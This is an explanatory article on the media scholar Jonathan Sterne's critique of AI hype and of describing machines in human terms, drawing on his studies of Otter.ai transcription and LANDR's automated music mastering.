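# Jonathan Sterne's critique of AI hype and of human metaphors for machines

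## Jonathan Sterne and what he said the term "AI" refers to

Jonathan Sterne (1970–2025) was a scholar of sound and media at McGill University in Montreal. In the last years of his life, he studied audio software that companies sell as artificial intelligence (AI), such as programs that transcribe speech, identify a speaker or prepare a song for release. He mainly criticized AI hype, meaning claims about AI that go beyond the evidence, and anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a machine as if it had human faculties such as hearing or understanding. He also warned against deanthropomorphization, which is describing a machine as if no people, and no ideas about people, were part of it.

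Sterne thought that people often used the term "AI" for quite different things. Before anyone can say whether AI listens, or whether it takes people's jobs, they need to know what they are calling "AI".

### From sound reproduction to AI

Sterne was James McGill Professor of Culture and Technology at McGill University, whose page on him lists sound studies, media history, disability studies, and science and technology studies among his fields. His work on AI built on two of his earlier books. One of them, *The Audible Past* (2003), is a history of how sound reproduction came about. Sterne rejected the common view that a recording is a more or less faithful copy of a sound that existed on its own. He wrote that recording "creates and organizes sonic events for the possibility of preservation and repetition", in a passage reprinted in dadadrummer's newsletter tribute, *for jonathan sterne*.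 A singer in a studio, for example, performs for the microphone, often in several takes, so there may never have been one complete performance for the record to copy.

*MP3: The Meaning of a Format* (2012) is about a small piece of software that nearly everyone has used. Sterne explained how it works in a 2014 interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, which Lovink republished in *Farewell to Jonathan Sterne* (2025) after Sterne's death. An MP3 encoder first removes redundant data, much as a .zip program does, which roughly halves the file without changing the sound. It then cuts the audio into thousands of very short frames and discards from each one whatever a mathematical model of human hearing predicts the listener will not notice. Sterne traced this approach to the telephone company AT&T, whose engineers looked for the smallest signal that kept speech intelligible so that the company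 could fit more calls onto a line.

Two points also apply to AI. The first is that audio software can have a theory of the human listener built into it, and that commercial infrastructure (the shared technical and commercial systems that a product depends on and must fit) can shape that theory. The second is Sterne's advice on method. He told Lovink that scholars of new media sometimes took their problems and concepts from "advertising, industry, or shallow press coverage", and that they should frame their own.

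He first published on AI in 2019, when he and Elena Razlogova of Concordia University wrote an article about LANDR, a Montreal company that has sold automated online mastering since 2014. Mastering is the last stage of audio production, which prepares a finished mix for release and playback. In *COMS 611*, the outline of a graduate seminar at McGill, Sterne (2024) recommends the article to students as an example of how he "got into" critical AI studies. Sterne and Razlogova (2021) published a second study of LANDR, *Tuning sound for infrastructures*.

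### "Often branded as artificial intelligence"

Machine learning is software whose behavior engineers fit to data instead of writing it rule by rule. A programmer could write a spam filter by hand, with a rule sending any message that contains the word "lottery" to the junk folder. With machine learning, the programmer collects thousands of messages that people have already sorted and runs a procedure that adjusts the filter's internal numbers until its sorting matches theirs. The finished filter may well send "lottery" messages to the junk folder even though nobody wrote that rule.

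Sterne treated "machine learning" as the description and "artificial intelligence" as the brand name. *COMS 611* (Sterne, 2022), the outline for the earlier of two versions of his McGill seminar, opens with the same words as the 2024 outline, describing machine learning as "often branded as artificial intelligence". The same sentence calls machine learning an expanding set of "political and technological operations", so it was not a purely technical term for him either.

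Calling a term a brand means that somebody chose it to help sell a product, and that the choice affects how customers, investors and reporters regard the product. "Machine learning" roughly describes how engineers made the software, while "intelligence" suggests that the product has an ability, even if nobody has tested it yet.

Sterne's remark about AI does not imply that the product works badly, since a dictation program that gets two words in a hundred wrong has that error rate whatever its maker calls it. In both outlines, Sterne tells his students that the course website will run on McGill's MyCourses system, which he describes as "a branded version of D2L", a commercial teaching platform. He means that the university has put its own name on somebody else's software, not that the website is a fraud or will fail to load. If "branded" has the same sense in his remark about AI a few pages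 earlier, that remark leaves open how good the software is.

Sterne's remark about marketing does not show that no machine could be intelligent, which would take an argument about what intelligence is. He continued to use the term "AI" as most people do, while repeatedly reminding readers that it was a name. One of his stated goals for students in 2022 was that they should be able to "describe part of an AI system", and his McGill page describes changes in the media industries that "fly under the AI flag".

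Sterne sometimes also made claims about the technology itself, which need separate support. In *Making Orchestras Speak/Making Machines Listen*, an April 2022 podcast of the Society for Music Theory, he told Landon Morrison about a remark by the AI critic Meredith Whittaker that most AI is built on old algorithms (Morrison, 2022). Sterne took this to mean that the methods of statistical inference are not new, and that the innovations are almost entirely in processing and the amount of data. He made this sweeping claim in conversation and offered no evidence for it. Even if it is right, it counts against advertising that presents AI as a new kind of mind but is little evidence of what the systems can do, because an old method may succeed with vastly more data and computing power where it used to fail.

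Most of Sterne's examples come from machine listening, his term for machine learning that processes sound or uses data to produce it. His fullest definition is in the abstract of a talk at Dartmouth College, *In Search of the Humans in Machine Listening* (Leslie Center for the Humanities, 2024). Engineers tend to use the term more narrowly. In *'All possible sounds'*, a history of the field, Parker and Dockray (2023) quote a definition of machine listening as extracting useful information from sound. A program that identifies a speaker from a phone call fits both definitions, but one that composes a song from a typed request fits only Sterne's, because it produces sound without needing to take any in.

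Sterne's term is broad enough to include programs that only emit sound. It is odd to call that "listening" in any sense, so the term works better as the name of a family of technologies than as a description of what each one does. Mehak Sawhney, a doctoral student at McGill who spoke alongside Sterne in Morrison's podcast, listed five of these technologies: music information retrieval, natural language processing, voice identification, the analysis of voices for signs of health or emotion, and the analysis of ambient sound.

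### Technologies, claims and disguised labor

In the 2022 outline, Sterne wrote that "AI" sometimes refers to "a set of real technologies", sometimes to "a set of claims about technologies or industries", and sometimes to "exploitative social relationships masquerading as automated technologies". He gave no examples, so suppose that a company sells written transcripts of business meetings and calls its service AI.

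The company owns a program that engineers have fitted to thousands of hours of recorded speech and matching transcripts. The technology is real, and anyone with access to it can run a recording through it and count the wrong words in the transcript.

The company also claims on its website that the program understands every accent, and predicts in a presentation to investors that no firm will employ a stenographer in five years. Unlike the program itself, these claims can be true or false, careful or reckless. This category includes AI hype, but also claims without hype, such as an accurate error rate published by the company. Sterne's wording also covers claims about industries. For example, a firm may describe itself as an AI company when machine learning does only a small part of its work.

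Suppose the program cannot handle the noisier recordings, so the company sends them to people who type them up at home for a few cents a minute, while customers believe a machine did everything. In these cases, what customers call AI is an arrangement between the company and its typists. Sterne's phrase sets two conditions, exploitation and disguise, and either can occur without the other. The company could pay the typists well and still hide them, which would deceive its customers without exploiting its workers in the obvious sense, or it could exploit them openly by paying them badly and naming them on its website.

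Once these are separated, many ordinary statements about AI are true of one and false of another. "AI struggles with Glasgow accents" may be true of the program but false of the typists, one of whom grew up in Glasgow. "AI gets better every year" may be true of the program, if its error rate keeps falling, while the typists' pay stays the same and the website becomes more misleading. "AI is a sham" is fair to say of the hidden typing but false of the program, which does turn speech into text.

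Both sides of an argument can therefore have good evidence without addressing each other's claims. A reporter may find the typists while an engineer demonstrates that the program has a low error rate on clear recordings, and neither finding refutes the other. Sterne had a classroom rule for such cases, "More than one thing can be true", which meant that students should hold apparently contradictory ideas together and explain how both could be true in specific circumstances.

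The sentence comes from a course description, where Sterne did not say how often each case occurs or show that disguised labor is common, so readers should not conclude too much from it. The list is probably also incomplete. "AI" is the name of an academic research field too, and that fits none of his three descriptions neatly. The sentence can still be used to make a speaker say which thing they mean, since that requires neither a complete list nor evidence of how common each case is.

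Sterne dropped the sentence from the 2024 outline but kept the one about branding. He gave no reason, and the omission doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind. He still asked, in nearly the same words, whether AI raises new political questions or extends old antagonisms shaped by capitalism, racism, colonialism and other forms of power. He also added that the seminar would study "actually-existing sonic AI systems rather than prognostications". Prognostications about AI are what he would have called claims in 2022, so he was still separating the technologies from what people said about them.

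Both outlines tell students to treat the claims of "interested parties" as open to interpretation and analysis. Companies are the obvious interested parties, but Sterne seems to have been wary of other critical scholars' claims too. In both years he gave students a handout called "Things Critical Scholars Tend to Say About AI", and he warned against easy, prepackaged explanations from anyone. The first graded paper in 2022 asked students to compare how two authors describe an AI system and to say what each description leaves out: how the technology works, the resources it uses, how people experience it, or the institution around it.

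### The public record

Sterne never published a single full statement of these views. His own list of selected work, *Essays*, includes four pieces whose titles mention AI, machine learning or machine listening. In the only one he wrote alone, *Is Machine Listening Listening?* (Sterne, 2022), he asks whether the human word "listening" fits what the software does. He wrote the two LANDR studies with Razlogova and an article about the transcription service Otter.ai with Sawhney.

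Sterne planned the second seminar around an international symposium at McGill on 4–6 April 2024, "Machine Listening: Critical Perspectives". Groups of students were to interview the speakers on each panel, ask the first question after each talk, and edit the results for the website of Machine Listening, a research and art project. The Dartmouth talk followed on 1 May. Besides the podcast with Morrison, Machine Listening lists an interview with Sterne and Razlogova from 12 August 2022, about LANDR and the politics of automation more generally.

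Sterne planned to bring the work together in a book. In *About Jonathan*, he said he was writing *The Sound of AI* "with several coauthors". His post *Fall 2024* (2024), written in September at the start of a fellowship year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute, gave the full title as *The Sound of AI: Audio, Culture, and the Politics of Machine Learning*. He described it and another book as half-finished drafts, and did not expect to complete both by the following summer. He died on 20 March 2025, a date inferred from Phantom Power's *Remembering Jonathan Sterne (1970-2025)* (2025), a podcast tribute from three days later. No work of his on AI appears to have come out since.

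Sterne's home page also listed a newsletter and accounts on the social networks Mastodon and Bluesky. The newsletter's page does not open, and no readable post about AI has been found on any of the three.

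## Whether machines listen, and where the people are in machine listening

People readily say that a captioning program "listened" to a lecture. In *Is Machine Listening Listening?*, Sterne asked whether that is the right word. A program has no ears and no interest in what anyone tells it, but Sterne did not simply answer no, because he also doubted the usual picture of what people do when they listen.

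### What Sterne meant by listening

Sterne began with what the software does. Neville (2026), in the dissertation *Machine Listening, Unsettled*, quotes the essay's definition of machine listening as "the process of converting sound into data" and then putting those data through machine learning. This definition leaves out attention and understanding. It is also narrower than the one Sterne used at Dartmouth two years later, which included programs that only produce sound. The first step, converting sound into data, is the same for a eulogy and a barking dog. In his podcast conversation with Morrison, Sterne said that such software may turn a voice into a spectrogram, a chart of how the energy at each pitch changes over time, and that the fact that it is a voice is then "sort of secondary".

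Damianakis (2024) reports in *Spiralling Out of a Shell* that Sterne found little agreement about what machine listening is, but thought that most of the debates shared a human-centered notion of listening. Damianakis gives examples of this notion from music technology, including the musician and engineer Robert Rowe, who wrote in 1993 that humans are "the best, indeed the only, model of successful music listeners".

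If Rowe is right, asking whether a machine listens means asking whether it does what a person does. But people listen in very different ways, so it is hard to say which person the machine would have to match. A piano tuner listens for the slow beating between two strings and may not notice the tune, while someone with a hearing aid at a noisy party may be lip-reading half of a sentence.

Sterne proposed treating listening as "a set of techniques" that people develop, repeat and change over time. A medical student with a stethoscope, for example, has to learn which noises to ignore and which to call a murmur. Doctors who use a stethoscope listen differently from doctors who press an ear to the chest, but the stethoscope does not listen by itself.

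Sterne and Sawhney (2022), in *The Acousmatic Question and the Will to Datafy*, added that listening is always "a relational practice, whether or not computers are involved", so it matters who is listening to whom, and for what purpose. They argued that nobody can delegate listening entirely to a computer, because the people who set it to work have their own purposes, such as sorting callers or predicting callers' behavior. They also warned against simple oppositions between authentic human listening and inauthentic machine listening.

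Sterne seems to think that machines take part in listening but do not do it alone. This is an inference from his article with Sawhney and from Neville, who quotes him calling machine listening a "scene" in which people debate the form, function and meaning of listening. Neither Neville nor Damianakis quotes a direct answer from the essay on whether machines listen.

Many people who ask whether a machine listens want to know whether anything in it understands what they said. Sterne's account of listening as a relational practice doesn't answer that question. It also can't explain by itself what is new about a transcription program, since a tape recorder takes part in listening too.

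Damianakis also quotes Sterne as saying that any theory of the listening in machine listening must be a theory of power as well. Sterne's reason was that machine listening is closely tied to state surveillance and to corporate attempts to enclose more of human interaction. This claim is about how companies and governments use the technology now. It applies most clearly to a service that sends recordings to a company's servers, and less clearly to a captioning program that runs on a deaf student's own laptop and sends no data elsewhere.

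### From a spoken phrase to a transcript

In 2021, Sterne gave a Zoom talk to an audience at MIT about his book *Diminished Faculties*, which came out some months later. MIT CMS, the university's media studies program, posted a transcript generated by the online service Otter.ai, "with human corrections during and after".

When someone asked about design and disability, Sterne brought up products that companies present as helpful to disabled people but also serve another economic or political function. His collaborator Mara Mills calls this the "assistive pretext", a term that also appears in Machine Listening's description of an interview with her and three colleagues. The MIT transcript has it as "assisted pre tax".

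A transcription program typically turns speech into text in several steps. First, the microphone turns changes in air pressure into an electrical signal, and the computer measures that signal thousands of times a second. This is ordinary digital recording, and there is little reason to call it listening yet, since it produces the same kind of data from Sterne's voice as from a dishwasher.

The program then cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures each frame's energy in different bands of pitch. Engineers often make the bands narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, because people hear smaller differences between low pitches. "Listening" is more apt here, since the program keeps some differences between sounds and discards others, as the piano tuner does. But engineers chose which differences to keep with human hearing in mind.

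Next the program has to find words. Engineers have fitted it to many hours of speech with matching transcripts, and it uses two kinds of evidence: how well a phrase matches the sounds, and how likely the phrase is in the first place. In the classic design, the program multiplies the two:

P(words | sounds) ∝ P(sounds | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the speaker used these words, given the recording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sounds fit "assistive pretext" twice as well as "assisted pre tax", but that "assisted pre tax" is six times as likely beforehand, because "pre-tax" comes up in so many business meetings while Mills's term is rare. The right phrase then scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the wrong one 1 × 6 = 6, so the program would choose the wrong one. Many newer systems do both jobs in one network, but they can still choose a common phrase over a rare one.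 Otter.ai does not disclose how its program works, so this is only a likely explanation of the mistake.

The program then prints the words it has selected. It may revise them as more speech arrives, which is why live captions sometimes change. Nothing on the page distinguishes a mistake like "assisted pre tax" from the correct words around it.

The last step was human correction. Sterne's talk was partly about the "Dork-o-Phone", his name for the portable amplifier he wore around his neck after cancer paralyzed one of his vocal cords. The name is correct in most of the transcript, probably because somebody fixed it, but "darker phone" and "dog phone" remain in a few places. The corrector also missed "assisted pre tax", perhaps because they had never come across Mills's term. Human listening also depends on prior knowledge, but a person can notice that "tax" makes no sense in an answer about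 disability and ask Sterne what he said.

Saying that Otter.ai "misheard" Sterne is harmless as a description of the result. The word is misleading if it suggests that the program was following his argument and lost track of it, because none of the steps above requires the program to know what a pretext is. It also draws attention away from the people the captions are for, such as a hard-of-hearing audience member who listens to the speaker by reading.

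In the same answer, Sterne said that Otter.ai's captioning was better than anything he had seen before, apart from human captioners, who would always do better "at least for the time being". But he objected that the company was also "voice printing" the people it transcribed.

### Otter.ai and the question "Who is this?"

Sterne and Sawhney develop this objection in their article by critically reading documents and examples, not by testing the software. They read Otter.ai's terms of service as of April 2021 and examined a faulty transcript of one of their own meetings, with Sterne in Montreal and Sawhney in Kolkata. They also drew on interviews with computer scientists in India and on other scholars' work. They report no error rates and no interviews with Otter.ai's staff.

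They took their main idea from the musicologist Nina Sun Eidsheim. In *The Race of Sound*, Eidsheim uses the term "acousmatic question" for the question people ask when they hear a voice, "Who is this?" She argues that the sound of a voice can never fully answer it, because listeners supply much of the answer themselves. One of her cases is the singer Jimmy Scott, whose voice never dropped at puberty because of a medical condition. She compared the pitches he and other singers reached to challenge common ideas about men's and women's voices.

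When people hand this question to machines, Sterne and Sawhney wrote, the output is always a "probabilistic guess", though companies and governments may treat it as a fact about the speaker. They were harshest about software that is supposed to detect lies, emotions or illness in a voice. They found no evidence that it works for lies or emotions, and compared all such guesses to phrenology, the old practice of reading character from the shape of the skull.

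Otter.ai labels passages "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", which is its version of the acousmatic question. In the authors' own transcript, it gave some words to the wrong person and left one passage with no speaker, although only two people were talking. They concluded that the company asks this question of all the speech it processes.

Otter.ai's speaker labels show only that the program tries to tell voices apart within one meeting, which it can do without knowing whose they are or recognizing them the following week. Sterne and Sawhney made a much stronger claim, that Otter.ai had created profiles of millions of speakers, and supported it mainly with the terms of service. Under these terms, customers kept ownership of what they said and could delete their recordings, but had no rights to "the Machine Learning generated in the course of providing the Service". From this, they inferred that the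 company's real interest was in data about voices, and that speakers had no rights to their own profiles.

The clause shows that Otter.ai reserved for itself whatever its software learned from customers' speech. But it doesn't mention profiles or voiceprints, and a company that only wanted to own its improved software could have written the same clause.

The authors were more cautious about hidden labor. They thought Otter.ai probably paid people piece rates to correct transcripts, because uploaded recordings sometimes took much longer to transcribe than to play and other studies had found such workers behind supposedly automated services. But they said they could not be certain, since processing bottlenecks might explain the delay and the company's official position was that machine learning did everything.

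Behind all this they saw a "will to datafy", the desire to turn as much of life as possible, including speech, into data that someone can store and process, even when nobody yet knows what the data will be for. They said they were interested in the desire, whether or not any particular attempt succeeded. This makes the idea hard to test, since a failed project counts as evidence for it just as much as a successful one.

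Sterne and Sawhney called real-time transcription a lifeline for people who are hard of hearing or have ADHD, and noted that it also helps non-native speakers. They did not want to take captions away, but argued that people can need a service without having to accept the company's terms for it. Zoom also lets a meeting's host appoint a human transcriber, so a university could hire one and pay them fairly, though this would cost more. Sterne nevertheless turned on automatic transcription in his own courses in 2020–21, after explaining the problems to his students.

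### Languages with little training data

Software that learns from recordings does badly in languages with few recordings, which engineers call "low-resource". Sterne and Sawhney objected to the obvious remedy of collecting more speech, or at least to the way companies and governments go about it. They argued that if people describe a program's failures as a gap in its data, every complaint about exclusion becomes a reason to collect more of it.

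Sterne and Sawhney discuss a 2020 study in which Basil Abraham and colleagues collected recordings of Marathi, an Indian language, from villagers in rural Maharashtra, residents of slums in the city of Kolhapur, and university students in Mumbai. The low-income groups' recordings were similar in quality to the students'. The researchers concluded that poor people could earn money by supplying speech data. Sterne and Sawhney saw "soft coercion", because a hungry person is unlikely to turn down the work over what may later happen to recordings of their voice. They added that the benefits would never get back to the speakers, some of whom had no smartphone or internet access. "Never" goes further than the evidence, since people who are offline may get a phone in a few years, but the researchers had not built anything these speakers could use at the time.

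The authors preferred Mobile Vaani, an Indian service for people with low incomes, many of whom cannot read. A user calls a number and hangs up, the service calls back, and the user finds information through a spoken menu. The service does not require registration or a smartphone, and it does not have to turn the caller's speech into data for analysis. The menu works without a speech recognizer, though it cannot do tasks such as transcribing a meeting.

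A Māori example complicates the argument. OpenAI's Whisper speech recognition model, released in 2022, covered te reo Māori. Papa Reo, an Indigenous team building its own language technology, pointed out that OpenAI had probably taken the Māori recordings from websites without the community's consent. Neville reports that Whisper had a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred words spoken) of 73% in te reo Māori, against 53% for Papa Reo's system. Papa Reo's system was clearly better but still made many mistakes.

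Papa Reo also turns speech into data, but under Indigenous rules about who controls the data and what the community gets in return. Sterne and Sawhney wrote that the problem was the corporate and state will to datafy the voice "in the first place", which would make the dataset's size and balance irrelevant. Papa Reo's example suggests that much depends on who collects the data. That fits better with the end of their article, where they recommended asking "Who is this for?" instead of "Who is this?"

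### The people inside the system

At Dartmouth on 1 May 2024, Sterne warned scholars against the opposite error, excessive deanthropomorphization. According to the abstract posted by the Leslie Center for the Humanities, he accepted the usual warnings against excessive anthropomorphism but wanted to know what kinds of humans, "imagined and real", exist inside machine listening systems. He was answering scholars who saw machine learning as a sign of posthumanism, the view that traditional ideas about human beings have lost their relevance.

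The abstract introduces this second warning with "we suggest", but it names Sterne as the only speaker and does not explain who else "we" refers to. The talk does not seem to have appeared in print. *Essays*, Sterne's own list of publications, cannot confirm this because its latest entry dates from June 2023.

The two warnings are compatible. Anthropomorphism is a mistake about what a program can do, such as thinking it understands a joke because it transcribed one, while deanthropomorphization is a mistake about what went into the program. A player piano has no sense of rhythm, but the paper roll inside it may preserve the timing of the pianist who recorded it. Someone who praises the piano's feeling for the music makes the first mistake, and someone who says no musician contributed to the performance makes the second.

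It is easy to credit software with an ability it may not have and, at the same time, leave out the people involved. A company does both if it boasts that its software "understands every word" while typists correct the transcripts. Sterne warned only against excess in each direction, so he was not asking people to stop using the word "listening" for machines.

Morrison's podcast episode contains a good example of the people Sterne had in mind, though Morrison tells it as part of his own history of the technology. Orchidée, a program that helps composers imitate a recorded sound with orchestral instruments, includes models of how the inner ear passes on sound and how loud a sound seems to a listener. Its way of comparing tone colors comes from decades of listening experiments. In one from 1977, John Grey played pairs of tones based on 16 orchestral instruments to twenty "musically sophisticated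 subjects" at Stanford University and asked them to rate how similar each pair was. When a program of this kind matches a voice to a trombone, it relies on research in which people like Grey's subjects judged what sounds alike.

The example also explains how Sterne could complain in 2022 that debates about machine listening were too human-centered, and in 2024 that scholars were forgetting the humans. His first complaint was about using an idealized human listener as the standard for all listening. But engineers have built versions of that listener into their software, so scholars who leave people out cannot ask whose hearing the engineers chose. In this example, it was the hearing of twenty musically trained people at Stanford, a narrow sample of listeners.

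How many real listeners a given system contains is a separate question that takes investigation to answer. At Otter.ai, their presence was an inference. The anthropologist Beth Semel found some directly when she studied a project to build a smartphone app that would predict bipolar episodes from a person's speech. As Neville recounts, the app depended on the hidden work of human annotators who labeled speech recordings. They had to do what Semel calls "listening like a computer", ignoring what the speakers were saying, as far as anyone can, and attending only to the patterns of sound.

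## What automated music mastering showed about AI, labor and infrastructure

Sterne studied LANDR more closely than any other machine listening company. He and Sawhney knew Otter.ai from using it and reading its terms of service, but LANDR was based in Sterne's own city. He and Elena Razlogova visited its offices, interviewed one of its founders and knew some of its employees socially. Sterne also played in bands and mixed records, so he could hear what the service did to his own music.

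### What a mastering engineer does

A mastering engineer usually receives a stereo mix, in which someone has already balanced the voice and the instruments. The engineer works on the recording as a whole, raising or lowering bands of frequencies (equalization), evening out loud and quiet passages (compression) and adjusting the balance between left and right. Sterne and Razlogova compared mastering to typesetting a book and making the page proofs.

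When music came out on discs, mastering engineers had to keep too much bass from ruining the master disc or even the lathe that cut it. In *Audio Signal Processing in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Steinmetz, Uhle and colleagues (2025) describe the job today as improving the sound, making an album's songs consistent, and making sure they work on anything from headphones to the speakers at a large event. Engineers also have to meet loudness standards.

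A small calculation shows why these standards matter. Engineers measure a track's average loudness in LUFS (loudness units relative to full scale), where music has negative values and a difference of one unit equals one decibel. Suppose that a band delivers a track at −8 LUFS to a streaming service that plays everything at −14 LUFS:

−14 − (−8) = −6 dB

The service turns the track down by 6 dB, roughly halving its amplitude, so highest peaks at −1 dB would drop to −7 dB. A gentler master of the same song, with an average of −14 LUFS and peaks at −1 dB, plays unchanged. Both versions now have the same average loudness, but the drum hits in the gentler one can stand out by 6 dB more. Heavy compression therefore gives the first version no loudness advantage on this service, though it would still be louder on a system that doesn't adjust the volume.

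### From upload to finished file

LANDR's tagline, "Create, we'll do the rest", echoed a Kodak slogan from 1888. In its advertising, the company told musicians to "think self-driving cars and Shazam" (an app that identifies songs). *Automating the black art* (Birtchnell and Elliott, 2018) quotes LANDR's head of product design calling the company's AI "a new form of life".

To master a song with LANDR in 2018, a customer dragged the mix onto its web page and watched an animation while the software analyzed it. They then listened to a preview, chose one of three "intensities", paid, and received the master a few minutes later. A higher intensity made the track louder and reduced the difference between its loud and quiet parts. Unlimited mastering cost between 4 and 25 US dollars a month, while engineers like the two Sterne hired for his own records charged 75 to 150 dollars per hour or per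 track. LANDR could also send the finished song to Spotify, Apple Music and other services.

Less is certain about how LANDR's software works. Justin Evans, a co-founder of LANDR, told Sterne and Razlogova in 2016 that the company had obtained unmastered mixes from a record company's vault, along with the finished masters of the same songs. Such pairs suit supervised machine learning, which needs examples of both the input and the desired output. LANDR used some of the pairs to train its software and others to test it, and customers' uploads later became its main source of data. The company also said its software extracts a "musical fingerprint" from each track. The researchers could not verify Evans's account.

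LANDR kept secret how the software gets from the fingerprint to the finished file. The authors considered three possibilities:

- A neural network might transform the sound from beginning to end. They thought this unlikely, because they found no patent for it and no success at it in the engineering literature.
- People might secretly be doing the work. They thought this unlikely too, because LANDR would have needed too many engineers.
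- The software might choose the closest of a stock of presets (ready-made settings) and then process the track conventionally. They thought this the most likely.

Larry Crane, the editor of the recording magazine *Tape Op*, thought LANDR's result sounded like a preset and matched it himself within minutes. Sterne found that LANDR seemed to treat a file the same way on different days, and an engineer who audits such services told him the same thing. This consistency isn't evidence for presets, since a trained neural network normally also gives the same output for the same input. Even if the guess that LANDR uses presets is right, its claim to use machine learning could be true, because the program may have learned from data which preset to choose.

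At a trade show in January 2019, Sterne saw how loosely companies used the term "machine learning". iZotope, a competitor of LANDR, was demonstrating its mastering software. While the audience waited for the program to finish, the presenter said "now it's doing some machine learning". When Sterne asked about this afterwards, the presenter conceded that it was processing the sound as any other program would. The engineers may have used machine learning when they designed it.

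### Looking at what surrounds the software

The authors could not see how LANDR's software worked, so they began with what they could observe. Their 2019 article first covers the music and technology industries, then Montreal's music scene, and then LANDR's users, web page and sound. They interviewed musicians, mastering engineers and Crane, and attended public events at the company.

The algorithm's secrecy was only one reason for this approach. Full knowledge of the algorithm would not have shown why a band uses LANDR, what the company's investors expect, or whether musicians regard the result as mastering. It would have helped answer other questions, such as whether the company described its product accurately.

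The approach also let them check Evans's explanation for why LANDR had no partnership with Bandcamp, a site where independent musicians sell their work. Evans told them that Bandcamp's artists already used LANDR. But of hundreds of Montreal artists on the site in August 2018, only 39 credited LANDR with mastering. Others may have used it without saying so, but the count is weak support for Evans's claim.

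For many musicians, the alternative to LANDR was a friend's help or no mastering at all. The punk band Heathers chose LANDR mainly because of the cost. A band that included the electronic musician Nick Schofield used it once, for an unfunded album, and paid for professional mastering when the band had a grant.

Sterne also ran his own mixes through LANDR. One was a rock song with a distorted bass solo, which the software flattened into the rest of the music. He spent several hours trying to get around this, but when he turned the bass up, LANDR turned it down further. Sterne and his co-author suggested that many customers mix at home, where it is hard to hear low frequencies accurately, so a sudden surge of bass is far more likely to be a mistake than a solo. Freddy Knop, a mastering engineer in Berlin who plays bass, heard the solo at once and brought it out within a few minutes.

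LANDR's album option, new in 2018, made every song equally loud, so an acoustic ballad seemed louder than a rock song full of distorted guitars. These results come from one musician, Sterne, who tested his own recordings and knew which version was which. They show that LANDR could make these mistakes but not how often it did. Sterne still found the service useful for sending unfinished songs to his bandmates.

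Sterne and Razlogova attributed Knop's success partly to his having "heard the music as music, rather than as data". In 2021, they added that machine listening is "nothing like human listening". This contrast is sharper than the one Sterne drew with Sawhney in 2022, when they warned against simple oppositions between the two. It also isn't needed to explain Knop's success with the bass solo, because he could ask the band what they wanted, while LANDR's customers had three settings to choose from.

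The comparison with self-driving cars has a similar weakness, because a car has the fairly clear task of reaching an address without hitting anything, while even professionals disagree about what mastering is. Harris Newman, a Montreal engineer who mastered one of Sterne's records, thought it meant shaping a whole album, including the pauses between songs, and he called LANDR "just another layer of production". The authors concluded that whether LANDR can master music depends on whether one accepts its definition of mastering.

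### Investors, musicians and engineers

LANDR had raised 10.4 million Canadian dollars in venture capital. An independent mastering studio has to cover its costs and support an engineer or two, but LANDR also had to meet its investors' growth targets. It added music distribution, promotion and packs of recorded sounds. Mastering studios rarely expand like this, but technology companies often do, whether or not they use machine learning. The authors concluded that some of LANDR's most important effects came from its funding rather than its algorithms.

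LANDR drew employees, credibility and expertise from Montreal's music scene. The company hired local musicians, worked with the electronic music festival MUTEK and invited concert promoters to speak at its offices. In 2014, a reviewer complained that LANDR's software cut the low frequencies that electronic dance music needs. The company worked on the problem with musicians and engineers, and by 2018 the software handled such music better.

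One of these engineers left a well-paid college job to join LANDR, which laid him off after he helped train the software on dance music. He was angry about how the company treated him, though he admitted its software could work reasonably well. He then built a thriving business of his own, and some of his clients came to him because they were unhappy with LANDR's masters.

Sterne's three meanings of "AI" do not fit LANDR equally well. LANDR was a real technology, and anyone with an account could compare its results with an engineer's. The self-driving car and the "new form of life" were claims about it. Disguised, exploitative labor is harder to establish, since the authors did not think people were secretly mastering ordinary customers' songs. But Evans told them that for corporate clients such as film studios, LANDR combined machine learning with a human mastering engineer. The engineer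 LANDR laid off also partly fits this meaning, because customers with dance tracks benefited from his skill without ever seeing his name. However, he had done the work before they uploaded anything.

The authors also argued that LANDR devalues aesthetic labor, the work of judging how something should sound, while raising the standard that online recordings have to meet. Their example was "Luke", a pseudonym for an Atlanta producer who sells instrumental tracks to rappers. Producers like him did not normally pay for mastering, because the song was unfinished until the rapper recorded a vocal. Luke began running his tracks through LANDR to make them stand out. If his competitors did the same, they would all be paying for something none of them used to need, and unmastered tracks would begin to sound unprofessional.

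The authors compared this to Ruth Schwartz Cowan's history of household appliances, which reduced drudgery but raised expectations of cleanliness. In Luke's case, the higher standard might even make the product worse, because mastering leaves less room for the rapper's voice. His clients would be better off with the unmastered version.

This explains how automation could create work, but the evidence is one producer and a prediction about what others might do. The authors did not measure whether standards had risen. They based their claim that aesthetic labor was devalued partly on Crane, who thought LANDR simplified a complex process so that it could claim to perform that process, and partly on how the company treated the musicians and engineers who had helped it.

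None of the mastering engineers the authors met seemed to feel threatened by LANDR, and Crane had the same impression. The authors took this as evidence against the idea that AI's capabilities alone eliminate jobs. But Newman and Knop were established professionals with plenty of work, and people who had left the trade or never managed to enter it would have been harder to find. The authors did think that LANDR might eventually take jobs from engineers at the low end of the market.

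Other research from the time found more unease. Birtchnell and Elliott, who interviewed mastering engineers and observed work in nineteen studios, described AI as "both unsettling and beguiling" for the profession. But they expected new combinations of people and machines rather than simple replacement. Birtchnell's own study, *Listening without ears*, found that critical listening and intuitive performance were the parts of the job that were hard to simulate.

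### Infrastructure and the failure to automate mixing

Sterne and Razlogova use "infrastructure" mainly to mean the systems through which recorded music circulates, such as file formats, streaming services and recommendation systems. Mastering "tunes" a recording to these systems, for example when an engineer works with a streaming service's loudness level in mind. They mention only in passing that machine learning also needs processing power and human labor, at massive cost, and cite Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler on the difficulty of accounting for it. Sterne and Razlogova make no claims about LANDR's data centers or energy use.

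The company had first tried to automate mixing, under the name MixGenius. Evans told Complete Music Update that the company grew out of about ten years of research at Queen Mary University of London. Mixing involves separate tracks, perhaps three for one song and sixty for another, and the right balance depends on the genre and what the musicians want. Evans said the necessary dataset seemed impossibly large. Investors were also expecting results, so the company turned to mastering, where each example is one mix and one master.

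The authors concluded from this that automated mastering depended on four conditions. LANDR needed comparable recordings from before and after mastering. Most musicians had to know so little about the mastering industry that handing the job to a website did not feel like a great change. Commercial recordings had to sound similar enough to give the software a target, and other fields had to have developed suitable machine learning methods.

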